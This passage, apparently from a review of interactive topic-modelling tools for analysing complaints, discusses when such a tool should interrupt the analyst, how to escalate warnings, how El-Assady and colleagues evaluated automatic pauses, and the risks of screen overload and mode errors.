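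#### When the tool should interrupt

Published guidelines give some help with timing. Heer cites Eric Horvitz's 1999 principles, which include allowing for uncertainty about a person's goals and using dialogue to resolve the key uncertainties. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, by Amershi and colleagues (2019), advises designers to adapt a system cautiously, limiting disruptive changes, and to notify people when its capabilities change. The need to limit disruption is a reason not to retrain the embeddings every time the analyst labels a complaint. Notifications suit a new version of the software better than a routine update, because announcing every update would soon become a nuisance.

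Drawing on experience with alarms, Woods and Sarter describe how warnings that are often false or irrelevant distract people, and how people want to silence those that sound during more serious work. Simple thresholds don't solve this, because designers often set them so that the alarm comes too early or too late. Woods and Sarter recommend warnings that escalate gradually, like a colleague who mentions that a task is getting difficult before it goes wrong.

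In the complaints tool, a counter in the margin could always show how many complaints outside the edited topic had moved. If the count was well above the usual random variation, the affected topics could be highlighted. The tool would pause for confirmation only if an edit would move, say, a tenth of the collection. The right limits would depend on the data and would have to be found by testing.

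El-Assady and colleagues tested the timing of their tool's automatic pauses by comparing them with the points at which people thought the model had begun to deteriorate. Two-thirds of the pauses were justified, and the tool detected three-quarters of the points. These figures probably overstate the tool's accuracy, because the researchers picked the two best of 16 rules after trying them on the same two data sets.

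### Too many safeguards on one screen

An analyst with all these safeguards would have a preview panel, a marked-up map, a timeline, a grid of runs, a stream of suggestions and the complaints. Woods and Sarter warn against adding an indicator for each new problem, because more data on the screen makes it harder to find what matters. Eight of the 95 participants in Smith-Renner and colleagues' study found the tool overwhelming, though it showed little more than a list of topics, words and documents.

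New features can also bring back the problem they were meant to solve. El-Assady and colleagues' tool has one mode for building the tree and another, without direct editing, for comparing repairs. An analyst who forgets which mode she is in may drag a complaint to another topic and find that nothing happens. Woods and Sarter call this a mode error, and it was among the main sources of surprise in the cockpit. They recommend removing modes where possible and giving people more practice with the rest. Airlines short of training time often taught only the basic modes and left pilots to learn the harder ones on the job. Analysts usually learn that way too, so they should not need a tool's most complicated feature to find a mistake.
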